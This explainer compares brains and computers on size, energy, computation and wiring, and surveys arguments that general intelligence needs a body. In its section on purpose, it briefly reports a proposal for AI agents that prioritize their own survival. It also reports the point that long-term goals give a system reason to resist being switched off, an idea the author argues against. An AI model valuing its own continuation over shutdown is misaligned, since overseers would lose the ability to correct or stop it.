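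Animals provide little evidence for Moravec's claim that a system with human abilities could be "vastly smaller" than a human brain. Ravens are capable and have small brains, but they lack human abilities, and no animal that has them has a brain much smaller than ours. Natural selection also favored compact brains, partly because of the energy they use. Moravec may be right that physics allows something much smaller, but his argument rests on how evolution searches and what materials it had available.

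Requiring a machine to fit in a skull also makes a working design harder to find, because it rules out many designs that would otherwise work. In his own account of staged design, Moravec predicts that the first solutions will be larger and less efficient than they need to be. He expected early AI systems to be "inefficient kludges" that would help to design better ones. On his view, the first machine to match a person could well be much bigger than a person.

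## Must an artificial mind match a brain in volume, energy or wiring?

A computer can be much larger than a brain because most of the constraints that keep brains small don't apply to data centers. Heat and wiring limit both brains and computers, but in different ways.

| Limit | Effect on a brain | Effect on a computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birth | The head has to pass through the mother's pelvis | None |
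| Weight | The animal has to carry its brain everywhere | None, unless the computer rides in a robot |
| Food | Brain tissue uses a lot of energy even at rest | Electricity costs money, but supply can grow |
| Heat | Blood has to carry the heat away | Severe, because chips are hotter than tissue |
| Wiring | Long fibres take up space | Severe for direct links, milder for shared ones |
| Signal speed | At most about 120 metres a second | Severe for fast calculation, mild at a human pace |

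Birth limits brain size less than it seems to. A sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of ours, and human brains do most of their growing after birth. Some anthropologists think human pregnancy ends when it does because the mother cannot supply any more energy, in which case the limit is food rather than birth.

Heat is a bigger problem for engineers than for animals. A brain produces about 15 watts of heat per litre. One of Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks from 2024 produces about 120 kilowatts in roughly 1.5 cubic metres, or 80 watts per litre. Engineers can spread the racks out and pump in more coolant, so heat limits a computer's density more than its total size.

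Wiring gets harder as any system grows. If every unit had its own link to every other unit, a thousand times as many units would need about a million times as many links. Brains avoid this by connecting each neuron to only a tiny fraction of the others. Computers can also send many messages over the same wires. Moravec described a switching network in which any processor could send a message to any other every quarter of a microsecond. The switching hardware per processor grew only as the square of the logarithm of the number of processors, so going from a thousand processors to a million would increase it about fourfold. If several processors sent messages to the same one at once, only the message with the highest priority got through, and the other senders had to try again.

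### How large can a mind be before its signals arrive too late?

Suppose that any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds. Each signal then has 5 milliseconds to cross the system. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 120 metres a second, so the greatest possible width is

120 × 0.005 = 0.6 metres.

A sphere 0.6 metres wide has a volume of π/6 × 0.6³, or about 0.11 cubic metres. Signals in optical fibre or electrical cable travel at around 70% of the speed of light, or 210 million metres a second. At that speed, the same calculation gives a sphere 1,050 kilometres wide, with a volume of about 6 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres. Nick Bostrom published this comparison in 2014, and his volumes agree with these.

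The calculation for biological brains assumes that signals travel at 120 metres a second, which only thick, well-insulated fibres reach. The resulting volume of 0.11 cubic metres would hold more than 80 human brains, which suggests that signal speed has little to do with the size of ours. At 10 metres a second, however, the sphere would be 5 centimetres wide, which is smaller than a human brain. Delays within the nervous system can in fact reach 100 milliseconds.

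The electronic half leaves out heat. If hardware that produced as much heat per litre as a brain filled the larger sphere, each square metre of its surface would have to shed about 2.6 billion watts, roughly 40 times what a square metre of the Sun's surface emits. It also leaves out bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, reads its own memory at more than 3 terabytes a second, while a fast network link of 400 gigabits a second carries 50 gigabytes a second, less than a sixtieth as much. Two halves of a program 1,000 kilometres apart could exchange signals quickly but could not share much data.

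Ten milliseconds is also a human standard. A processor running at 2 gigahertz completes a step every half a nanosecond, in which time a signal travels about 10 centimetres. A neuron firing at its usual peak of 200 times a second has 5 milliseconds between pulses, long enough for a fast neural signal to travel 60 centimetres. So a machine whose parts must all keep in step at full speed has to be smaller than a brain would under the same requirement. A machine could be as large as the enormous sphere only if its distant parts seldom needed to exchange signals.

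### How much computing does a brain do?

Moravec made one of the first serious estimates, starting from the eye. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as having a million pixels. Neurons near the retina perform simple operations on the image, such as detecting edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer that performs one of these operations, so he assumed it performs a thousand of them on each image. At ten images a second, that makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second.

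The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories at the time, took at least 160 seconds to perform one. He therefore estimated that matching human vision would take about 1.6 million PDP-10s, then cut the number to 100,000 because a program could skip parts of the picture.

For his second estimate, he assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. By the same measure, a PDP-10 processed about 8.5 million bits a second. The brain's figure was therefore nearly five million times higher, though he rounded the ratio to "about a million". Neurons rarely change state that often, so his figure for the brain was closer to a maximum than an average.

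Moravec also noticed that the answer depended on the programming. The figure of 100,000 PDP-10s was for efficient machine code. Programs in interpreted Lisp, which is much easier to write, would need 10 to 100 times as many. He thought the components of perhaps one PDP-10 would be enough if engineers rewired them for vision alone. Therefore, even if we know exactly what a brain does, no single number of computers is equivalent to it.

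Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and compared four kinds of estimate. One scales up from a part of the brain that software can already imitate, as Moravec did with vision. Another uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, and a third is based on how much information the brain's parts can exchange.

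He gives the most weight to an estimate based on the signals that cross synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If neurons fire between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If each signal requires 1 to 100 floating-point operations, including those needed for learning, the estimate is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS.

Much of the uncertainty comes from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals. In the simplest model, a neuron with 1,000 inputs adds them up and applies one fixed rule to the total. This takes 1,010 operations if each addition counts as one and the rule counts as ten. In a more realistic model, ten branches might each process 100 inputs before passing on a result, which raises the number of operations to only 1,120.

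David Beniaguev and colleagues got a very different result when they trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS. For 100 billion neurons, that comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOPS. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

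Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for a high requirement. A smaller network might have worked, and the difficulty of predicting a thing is a poor guide to what it can compute. (His example is a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do a supercomputer's work.)

If a program has to update every synapse every millisecond, rather than only when a signal arrives, it must make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second. Other processes, such as hormone-like signals and the activity of non-neuronal cells, probably add less computation because they are mostly slower or less precise. An oxytocin neuron, for example, releases about one packet every few seconds.

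Experts also start from different assumptions. Some accept a simple model until someone shows that it fails, while others assume that every biological detail matters until someone shows that it doesn't. Neither group can check its answer, because nobody knows what most circuits in the brain are for. When Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, they found structure in the data but did not work out how the chip processes information.

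Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10% chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹. These are estimates of what would suffice, and a better algorithm might need much less. They also leave out memory. Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights in his brain simulation, so his program regenerated its anatomy at every step.

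### Forecasting AI from the brain

Moravec predicted that human-level computing power would cost a million dollars about ten years after he wrote. Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) compared estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. Forecasts like these estimated when computers would be fast enough, but not when anyone would know what software to run on them.

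Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to fix this in 2020 by estimating the computation needed to train a system as well as to run one. Her lowest biological reference point was the roughly 10²⁴ operations that a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOPS performs in a billion seconds, or 32 years. Her highest, about 10⁴¹, was an estimate of all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution. Other reference points were estimates of the training needed by a network about as large as a brain. She weighted them all, made assumptions about prices, spending and better algorithms, and arrived at a median date of about 2050 for AI that would transform the economy. In 2022 she moved the date to about 2040.

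Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, replied in 2021 that this kind of forecast never works. He compared this reasoning to arguing that AGI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because a brain uses 20 watts. The computation a task needs depends on the method, he argued, and AI methods keep changing. Brains use a different method, so a quantity measured in them need not have any fixed relation to what a machine will need. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's work as more useful for placing rough bounds on the date than for picking a year.

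The systems built since then fit Yudkowsky's criticism fairly well. The research group Epoch AI put the training of xAI's Grok 4 (2025) at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 500 times Cotra's figure for a human lifetime. GPT-4 had already passed that figure in 2023 without matching people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The evolutionary figure is still more than 10¹⁴ times higher than Grok 4's, so no existing system tests it. (The developers of the leading 2026 models generally keep their training figures private.)

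Running a trained model takes much less computation. DeepSeek-R1, an openly published Chinese model from 2025, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. At two operations per parameter and 50 tokens a second, it needs about 4 × 10¹² FLOPS for one conversation, less than 1/200 of Carlsmith's best guess for a brain. A system can therefore do a lot of skilled mental work with less computation than a brain may use, although DeepSeek-R1 could not do everything a person can.

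Cotra was right that growth in computing would drive much of the progress, but the brain figures didn't show which abilities a given amount of computing would produce.

### What is a fair comparison of energy?

A 300-megawatt AI data centre uses as much power as 15 million brains. But it serves many people at once and may also be training new models, so its power use isn't that of a single mind.

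A fairer comparison is of the energy used for one task. Google reported in 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A 20-watt brain uses that much in 43 seconds. If a person takes ten minutes to write an equivalent answer, their brain uses about 14 times as much energy as Gemini, and the rest of their body uses roughly four times as much as the brain.

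On long tasks, though, an AI could easily use more energy than a brain. An AI agent that spends hours on a programming problem might use a thousand times as much energy as a short answer, or 240 watt-hours. That would run a brain for 12 hours, so the brain of an expert who could solve the problem in an afternoon would use less.

Training also takes a lot of energy, but many users share it because every copy of a model can use the same training, whereas each person has to grow up separately. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train the model underlying R1. At the chips' rated 700 watts, that is nearly 2 gigawatt-hours, or as much as 560 brains would use in 20 years. Spread over ten billion answers, it would add 0.2 watt-hours to each.

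It is hard to say whether chips are less efficient than neurons at computing itself. An H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second on 700 watts, so if Carlsmith's best guess is right, matching the brain would take 35 times the brain's power. It would take 7 watts at the low end of his range and 70 kilowatts at the high end. Real programs rarely run a chip at its full rate, so all three numbers are too low by perhaps a factor of two or three.

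A machine that copied every synapse would need far more hardware. Even at one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would fill 100 terabytes. Each H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storage alone would take 1,250 of them, which together draw almost a megawatt at full load.

These costs affect who can afford AI and how quickly it spreads, but they don't show that a machine must run on 20 watts. An animal whose brain needed 700 watts would starve, but a company will pay for that much power if the work is worth more than the electricity. Energy becomes a firm limit when a robot has to carry its computer and run it from a battery.

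### How close are brains and chips to the physical limit?

Physics sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information. A memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and after erasure it has only one. That reduces the cell's entropy, and because total entropy cannot fall, the surroundings must gain at least as much in the form of heat. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that the minimum is

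E = kT ln 2

for each bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

At that energy per erasure, 20 watts could power nearly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations than that. Carlsmith bases his upper limit on this argument. He thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher, but doesn't regard the argument as conclusive. One difficulty is that simulating a physical process can take a great deal of computation even if the process itself uses very little energy.

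Brains and chips both use far more energy per operation than the minimum needed to erase a bit. If 10¹⁴ signals cross the brain's synapses each second, each signal uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 70 million times that minimum. An H100 chip uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or 240 million times the minimum. These figures are rough and not strictly comparable, because a synaptic signal and an arithmetic operation both involve more than one bit.

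In a similar comparison in the 1970s, Moravec put the brain at about 10⁻⁸ of the efficiency that physics allows, and the PDP-10 computer at 10⁻¹⁸. Most of the computer's disadvantage came from its organisation, since a standard logic gate on its own reached 10⁻¹⁰. The newest gates roughly matched neurons, and experimental superconducting gates were a thousand times more efficient, although cooling them used 100 times as much energy as running them.

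He concluded that someone could probably connect known types of gate into a machine that matched a brain on the same power or less, but that designing one would take far more human effort and computing than anyone had. The large gap between existing hardware and the physical minimum supports his claim that much smaller and more efficient minds are possible, but it gives no reason to expect one soon. No practical machine can run at that minimum, because computing quickly and reliably takes extra energy.

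### When does the wiring have to be copied?

Building a machine that can do what people do does not obviously require a brain's wiring diagram, but reproducing a particular brain does. Whole brain emulation means copying a brain's structure into software in enough detail that the software behaves as the brain would. A copy that is wired differently may be just as clever, but it will not have the same memories and habits.

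Even simple nervous systems have been hard to simulate. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections, known as a connectome, since 1986. Carlsmith found in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one in a wide range of situations. Computing power was not the main obstacle. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds or how its connections change.

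The most advanced work in 2026 is on fruit flies. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Its brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a map of a real fly's brain. Each simulated neuron builds up charge from its inputs, gradually loses it, and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. The body is a separate published model with 87 joints.

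The program passes information between the brain model and the simulated body every 15 milliseconds. For example, contact with virtual sugar activates the brain model's taste neurons, and two pairs of neurons known to be involved in turning steer the body. The brain model sets the direction and speed, while a walking program already trained to imitate real flies controls how each leg moves.

An adviser to Eon Systems drew a lot of attention by presenting the fly on social media as an uploaded brain. The company is more careful in its technical account, where it calls the activity in the visual system somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. The engineers chose many of the links between brain and body by hand, and used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. The model largely leaves out learning, hunger and hormones.

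Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that realistic walking proves little. They attached the worm's connectome to a simulated fly, randomly connecting 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial network by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues argue that randomly connected neurons could have replaced the worm's connectome.

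In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says that a random network might also make the Eon fly walk. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, accepts that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The criticism is strongest for walking, because a trained program controls the legs. It is weaker for feeding and grooming, because Shiu's earlier model, which had no body, linked taste and touch to the right command neurons using the wiring and the likely type of each connection. So the fly connectome contains useful information about behaviour, but the video is poor evidence of how much.

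A newly released connectome of a male fly prompted another round of demonstrations in September 2026, in which simulated flies seemed to play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most did not run a complete loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber fly had learned a single music track and hardly used what it saw.

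A brain map may also be the wrong guide, or at least an incomplete one. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports on a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026. The map shows local circuits throughout the body that a copy of the brain alone would miss. Together these circuits coordinate behaviour, which many biologists had assumed was controlled more centrally.

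Copying matters much less if the aim is only to perform the same task. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that move the stomach's muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit of this kind and found that very different connection strengths could produce nearly the same rhythm. In locusts, one neuron involved in avoiding collisions seems to do something like multiply its inputs, which a computer can do directly. Carlsmith gives both as examples of circuits that a program could replace with something simpler. But Eve Marder, who studies the stomach circuit, warned him that most models miss the circuit's smooth changes from one rhythm to another.

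Speed is another reason to depart from the brain's design. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that neurons are so slow that a brain can perform only about a hundred steps in a row in under a second. Brains make up for this by doing a huge number of things at once. A processor performs billions of steps a second, so it can reuse one circuit where a brain needs many copies.

### Chips that imitate neurons

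Neuromorphic chips borrow some of the brain's organisation without copying any particular brain. An ordinary computer uses a lot of time and energy moving data between memory and processor. A neuromorphic chip stores each connection's strength close to the circuit that uses it, and its artificial neurons mostly do work only when a signal arrives. This can save a lot of energy on tasks where most neurons are inactive most of the time, such as detecting movement in an otherwise still scene.

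One of the largest such machines, Intel's Hala Point (2024), has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and uses up to 2,600 watts. Scaled up to 86 billion neurons, it would use about 190 kilowatts. With 100 trillion synapses, it would use 2 megawatts, or 100,000 times what a brain uses. Its artificial neurons can run faster than real ones, which makes up part of the difference, but a brain-like design has clearly not been enough to match the brain's efficiency.

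Neuromorphic hardware has also contributed little to recent progress in AI. Large language models keep most of their units active and need enormous numbers of multiplications, which ordinary AI chips do well. If neuromorphic chips become important for general intelligence, it will probably be because they make it cheaper or let it run on a battery.

### Do brains learn from less data?

The brain still appears to learn much more than a language model does from the same amount of language. A child typically hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, about 100,000 times as many.

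Children also learn from everything they see, hear and touch. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that this makes up the difference. By one estimate, a human retina sends the brain 10 million bits a second. At that rate, one eye sends roughly 70 terabytes in the 16,000 or so hours a four-year-old has been awake, slightly more than DeepSeek's training text. But most of what an eye sees in one second is the same as in the second before, which weakens the comparison, and blind children learn to talk without any visual input.

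Evolution also gives the child a head start, but the human genome contains less than 800 megabytes of information, far too little to set 100 trillion synapses one by one. It must mostly specify a general layout and some rules for learning. Knowing those rules could help engineers a lot, and this is probably the best remaining reason to study the brain's wiring, even for someone who doesn't want to copy it.

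The gap in data between children and language models partly reflects a difference in what they end up knowing. A language model trains on millions of documents on law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages, which no child reads, and once trained it can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Developers have made up for inefficient learning from text by using more data. Robots have no comparable store of recorded experience, so learning quickly from what their own bodies do matters much more for them.

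## Why do some researchers hold that general intelligence needs a body?

Alan Turing considered giving a thinking machine a body and decided against it. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote in 1948 for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he imagined replacing every part of a person with machinery, including cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. The result would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical. He proposed starting with a brain that had at most sight, hearing and speech, and trying it on games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. (Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev, in *What’s Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, credit this choice of subjects to his better-known paper of 1950, but it was already in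 the 1948 report.)

Turing doubted that his bodiless machine could learn a language, because language learning seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement. Language models have since learned dozens of languages without either. Researchers who think general intelligence needs a body therefore have to explain what these models still lack. They have given four main answers, which concern meaning, skill, purpose and the human mind in particular. People often treat these answers as one, but an engineer would have to do something different to satisfy each.

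### Meaning

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how a symbol could mean anything to the system that uses it. His example was learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, in which every definition consists of more symbols you don't understand. If you already spoke another language, you might eventually manage, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, because you would know what people tend to write about. Harnad thought the task would be impossible if Chinese were your first language, and added in a note that having all of Chinese literature would not help.

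Harnad built on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces perfect replies by following rules about the shapes of the characters. The replies have meaning only for the people outside the room. Harnad concluded that a computer's symbols likewise have meaning only because people interpret them.

Harnad proposed linking only a starting set of words directly to the senses and defining other words in terms of them. A system first stores copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors, which lets it judge how alike two horses look. It then learns which features separate horses from everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn the features from labelled examples. Once the system has names for horses and stripes, it can learn from a description that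 a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first one it sees.

This is quite close to how image models learn from captioned pictures, and it requires much less than a body. Harnad left motor skills out of his 1990 scheme, although he expected them to matter too. His full test was more demanding and called for a robot that could handle and describe objects as well as a person can. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) still denies that ChatGPT understands what it writes, though he admits that its abilities surprised him. He thinks its words are grounded only indirectly, through people who have seen and touched the things they write about.

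*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) offers the best reply to Harnad. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that linking the word "horse" to a stored image only links one internal state to another, and something must still make the image about horses. They argue that this depends on a system's causal history with the world, and that a model trained on text can have the right kind of history, particularly if people have rated its answers and further training has favoured the higher-rated ones. On their account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. I find their objection to Harnad more convincing than their own account, because people who rate answers may reward what sounds true.

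Researchers still seem to disagree about the symbol grounding problem. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls the problem ill-posed, because posing it assumes that a mind is a symbol system, and cites a paper by the roboticist Luc Steels whose title states that the problem has been solved. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents text as ungrounded.

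For AGI, it matters more whether relying on ungrounded symbols would limit what a system can do. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages between two stranded people. They predicted that it would fail when one of them asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often answer such questions plausibly. Harnad himself wrote in 1990 that grounding was strictly a problem for people who want to model the mind, not for AI in general. He saw no reason to require grounding if ungrounded symbols could perform a task, though he suspected that robots and machine vision would benefit from it.

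The argument applies to any system whose words are supposed to mean something to the system itself, but a definition of AGI based on capabilities doesn't require such meaning. Harnad argues that Searle could carry out a chatbot's program by hand but could not become a robot this way, because sensing and moving are physical processes. A simulated body probably wouldn't satisfy Harnad, because a simulated robot is still a program that Searle could carry out by hand.

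### Skill

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972, updated in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI researchers for trying to write common sense down as facts and rules. He argued that people cope with everyday situations through bodily know-how rather than memorised rules. Most adults can judge how close to stand to a stranger, a colleague or a sick friend, but could not write instructions that cover every case. Any rule also needs a further rule to specify when it applies, and so on without end.

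He was largely right about rule-based systems. Harnad described their typical failure, in which a program answers questions about a scene sensibly but turns out to lack the information that a phone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Adding a rule fixes that case but leaves countless others unfixed.

But neural networks learn from examples, so they may learn things that nobody can write as rules. By 1992 Dreyfus accepted that networks avoid the problem with rules, but he argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared our needs and had a body like ours. This is a narrower claim, because a machine could generalise well without generalising as people do.

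Human writing also contains a good deal of information about bodies. *From text to motion* describes how GPT-4, with no extra training, directed a humanoid robot through actions such as pretending to take a selfie or imitating a ghost. Miming is much easier than tying a shoelace, so this is only modest evidence against Dreyfus.

In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that engineers build robots in layers. Most mobile robots of the time instead built an internal model of the room, planned a route and then moved. In Brooks's design, the lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer linked sensors to motors and worked without the ones above it, and the engineers tested it in a real building before adding the next. One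 robot from his laboratory wandered through the offices collecting empty drink cans.

Brooks supported this approach with an argument from evolution. Evolution took billions of years to get from single cells to insects and fish, but language and expert knowledge appeared very recently. He inferred that perceiving and moving are the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place.

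Under the hard-steps model, however, the time a step took is a poor guide to how hard it was. The history of AI also counts against half of the argument. Brooks was right that perceiving and moving are hard, but machines did not have to master them before they could reason. Computers mastered chess, and later passed law exams, long before robots could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

Brooks's argument is strongest as a claim that giving a system a body is the easiest route to general intelligence. *Beyond mimicry* supports a mild version of this claim, reporting that systems that learn by interacting with physical or simulated environments often develop sturdier and more transferable skills than systems trained only on fixed data. Brooks insisted on real robots because engineers can too easily leave the difficult parts out of a simulation. This objection is practical and would not apply to a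 good enough simulator.

### Purpose

Some biologists and philosophers think that a living thing has purposes of its own, whereas a chess program plays to win only because someone designed it to. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described an organism as a system that continually produces the parts it is made of, a process they called *autopoiesis*. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch developed a related account of the mind, in which the way an animal acts helps to determine the world it perceives. In later work, Varela and Thompson used the example of a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Sugar is food only because the bacterium can live on it, and on this view things matter to an organism because it can die.

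The neurologist Antonio Damasio reached a similar position from medical cases. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described a patient called Elliot who had lost part of his frontal lobes during surgery for a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he made disastrous decisions and could spend hours on trivial ones. Damasio proposed that feelings linked to the state of the body normally mark some options as good or bad before a person reasons about them. He also thought that the brain can sometimes imitate these bodily signals without any change in the body. If so, a good enough model of a body might provide the same signals in a machine.

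Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a difficult, long-lasting goal in a complicated environment, and that a digital agent could have goals as demanding. Defenders of the life argument would object that a goal set by a programmer doesn't belong to the agent, but we regard our hunger and fear of heights as our own even though natural selection gave them to us. It is also unclear what a system would be unable to do if its goals weren't its own. Goals may even give rise to a drive to survive rather than depend on one, since a system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to keep itself running.

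A team led by the University of Southern California, with Damasio as a co-author, published a more practical version of this argument in the journal *Neuron* in April 2026. In the preprint, *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of embodiment. External embodiment means sensing and acting on one's surroundings, whether real or virtual. Internal embodiment means monitoring and regulating one's own state, as an animal does with its temperature and blood sugar. The researchers say that AI research has concentrated on the external kind and language models have nothing like the internal kind.

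Some researchers propose tests in simulation. In one, an agent's energy and temperature might change over time, and it would sometimes have to rest or look for food when it was supposed to be doing a task. Another would check whether an agent helps another agent in distress. The researchers report that in earlier experiments with simple learning agents, helpful behaviour appeared only when the agents' internal states were linked.

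The researchers' main example of what current systems lack is the ability to recognise a human figure from about a dozen dots placed at its joints. People see a person, but Google's Gemini 2.0 identified the dots as a constellation. The later Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, but failed when the picture was rotated by 20 degrees. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* attributes human success to a lifetime of bodily experience, but also says that newborns can recognise the figure. Newborns have had very little bodily experience, and Gemini improved between versions without acquiring a body. The example therefore looks more like evidence of weak visual training than of a missing body.

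The team also expects internal embodiment to make AI safer. In *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, McNulty (2026) quotes Kadambi as saying that AI systems have "no built-in costs or disincentives", whereas the need to survive restrains animals. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, go further and call for agents that prioritize their own continued existence and their ties to people. I doubt that this would make AI safer. Fear of death makes animals careful, but it also makes them fight, and a system that values its own survival has a reason to resist being switched off.

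Kadambi and colleagues call internal embodiment essential for generalising as people do. But McNulty reports that they don't think AI must copy human neurobiology, and UCLA Health says the internal signals could track things like uncertainty, processing load and confidence. Self-monitoring of this kind may well be useful, but it isn't an argument for a body, because a program could monitor all of these without even a simulated one.

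The original life argument is much stricter. It applies to any mind, and a simulated metabolism would not satisfy it because nothing would actually be keeping itself alive. Damasio's evidence comes only from people, and much of his theory is about consciousness rather than intelligence. According to *Probing for consciousness in machines*, he argues that consciousness is built up from the brain's representation of the body. A machine could match people at cognitive tasks whether or not it was conscious.

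### Human-like minds

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that pain cannot be one particular state of the human brain, since an octopus can presumably be in pain too. The idea that physically different systems can produce the same mental capacity is called *multiple realizability*. It is the usual philosophical basis for thinking that a computer could have a mind.

In *The Mind Incarnate* (2004), Lawrence Shapiro of the University of Wisconsin–Madison challenged the idea that a mind like ours could be built in many different ways. He argued that two things count as different ways of doing a job only if they use different methods. A corkscrew with two levers and a waiter's corkscrew meet this test, but a steel waiter's corkscrew and an aluminium one don't, because they differ only in material. Shapiro suspected that few ways of building a mind like ours would count as different by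 this test, and cited convergent evolution as part of his evidence.

Shapiro's argument counts against a human-like mind with a very different organisation, but not against one made of silicon. If silicon parts did exactly what neurons do, then by his standard they would be the same design in another material, like the aluminium corkscrew.

He also argued that a human-like mind needs a human-like body, because the brain's methods depend on the body's measurements. Hearing is a good example. A sound from one side reaches the nearer ear first. If we ignore the curve of the head, the delay is

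t = d sin θ / c,

where d is the distance between the ears, θ is the angle of the sound from straight ahead and c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres a second. With ears 20 centimetres apart, a sound directly to one side arrives about 0.58 milliseconds earlier at the nearer ear. Now put the same brain in a head half as wide. The delay falls to 0.29 milliseconds, and a brain that still assumed a 20-centimetre gap would place the sound only 30 degrees from straight ahead. We don't notice that the brain is relying on the width of the head, because it normally has the right value.

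But children can still tell where sounds come from as their heads grow, so the brain must be able to adjust. It needs the correct head measurement more than a particular head. An engineer could supply that measurement to a program or let the program learn it, and a simulated body with human proportions would presumably work as well. Vision raises the same issue, because the brain judges depth partly from the distance between the eyes.

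Shapiro's conclusion is also limited to minds like ours. Even if he is right, a machine with a different kind of mind could still match people on every task in a definition of AGI. His argument matters more to someone who wants a machine to think the way people do. *Minds in movement* (Barrett and Stout, 2024) describes the embodied view of cognition as recognising a deep continuity between physical action and abstract thought. If that view is right, a machine without a human body may reach the same conclusions as people in unfamiliar ways, which could make its mistakes harder to predict.

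### Would anything less than a robot be convincing?

Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that AGI requires a body and that only a robot could convince people that AGI had arrived. They say a planner cannot find a usable route without understanding things like headroom and how much weight a floor can bear. Language also leaves a lot out. For example, the sentence "Pork belly can be eaten" assumes knowledge of cooking, allergies and religious rules. An explanation of why a banana is ripe also eventually depends on someone having eaten one of that colour.

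These examples show that someone needs to have had a body at some point, but not that the AI does. People who have never eaten a poisonous mushroom can learn from a book which mushrooms to avoid. But recorded experience does not cover every unfamiliar situation, and where it doesn't, a system that could not inspect a floor would have to ask somebody or guess.

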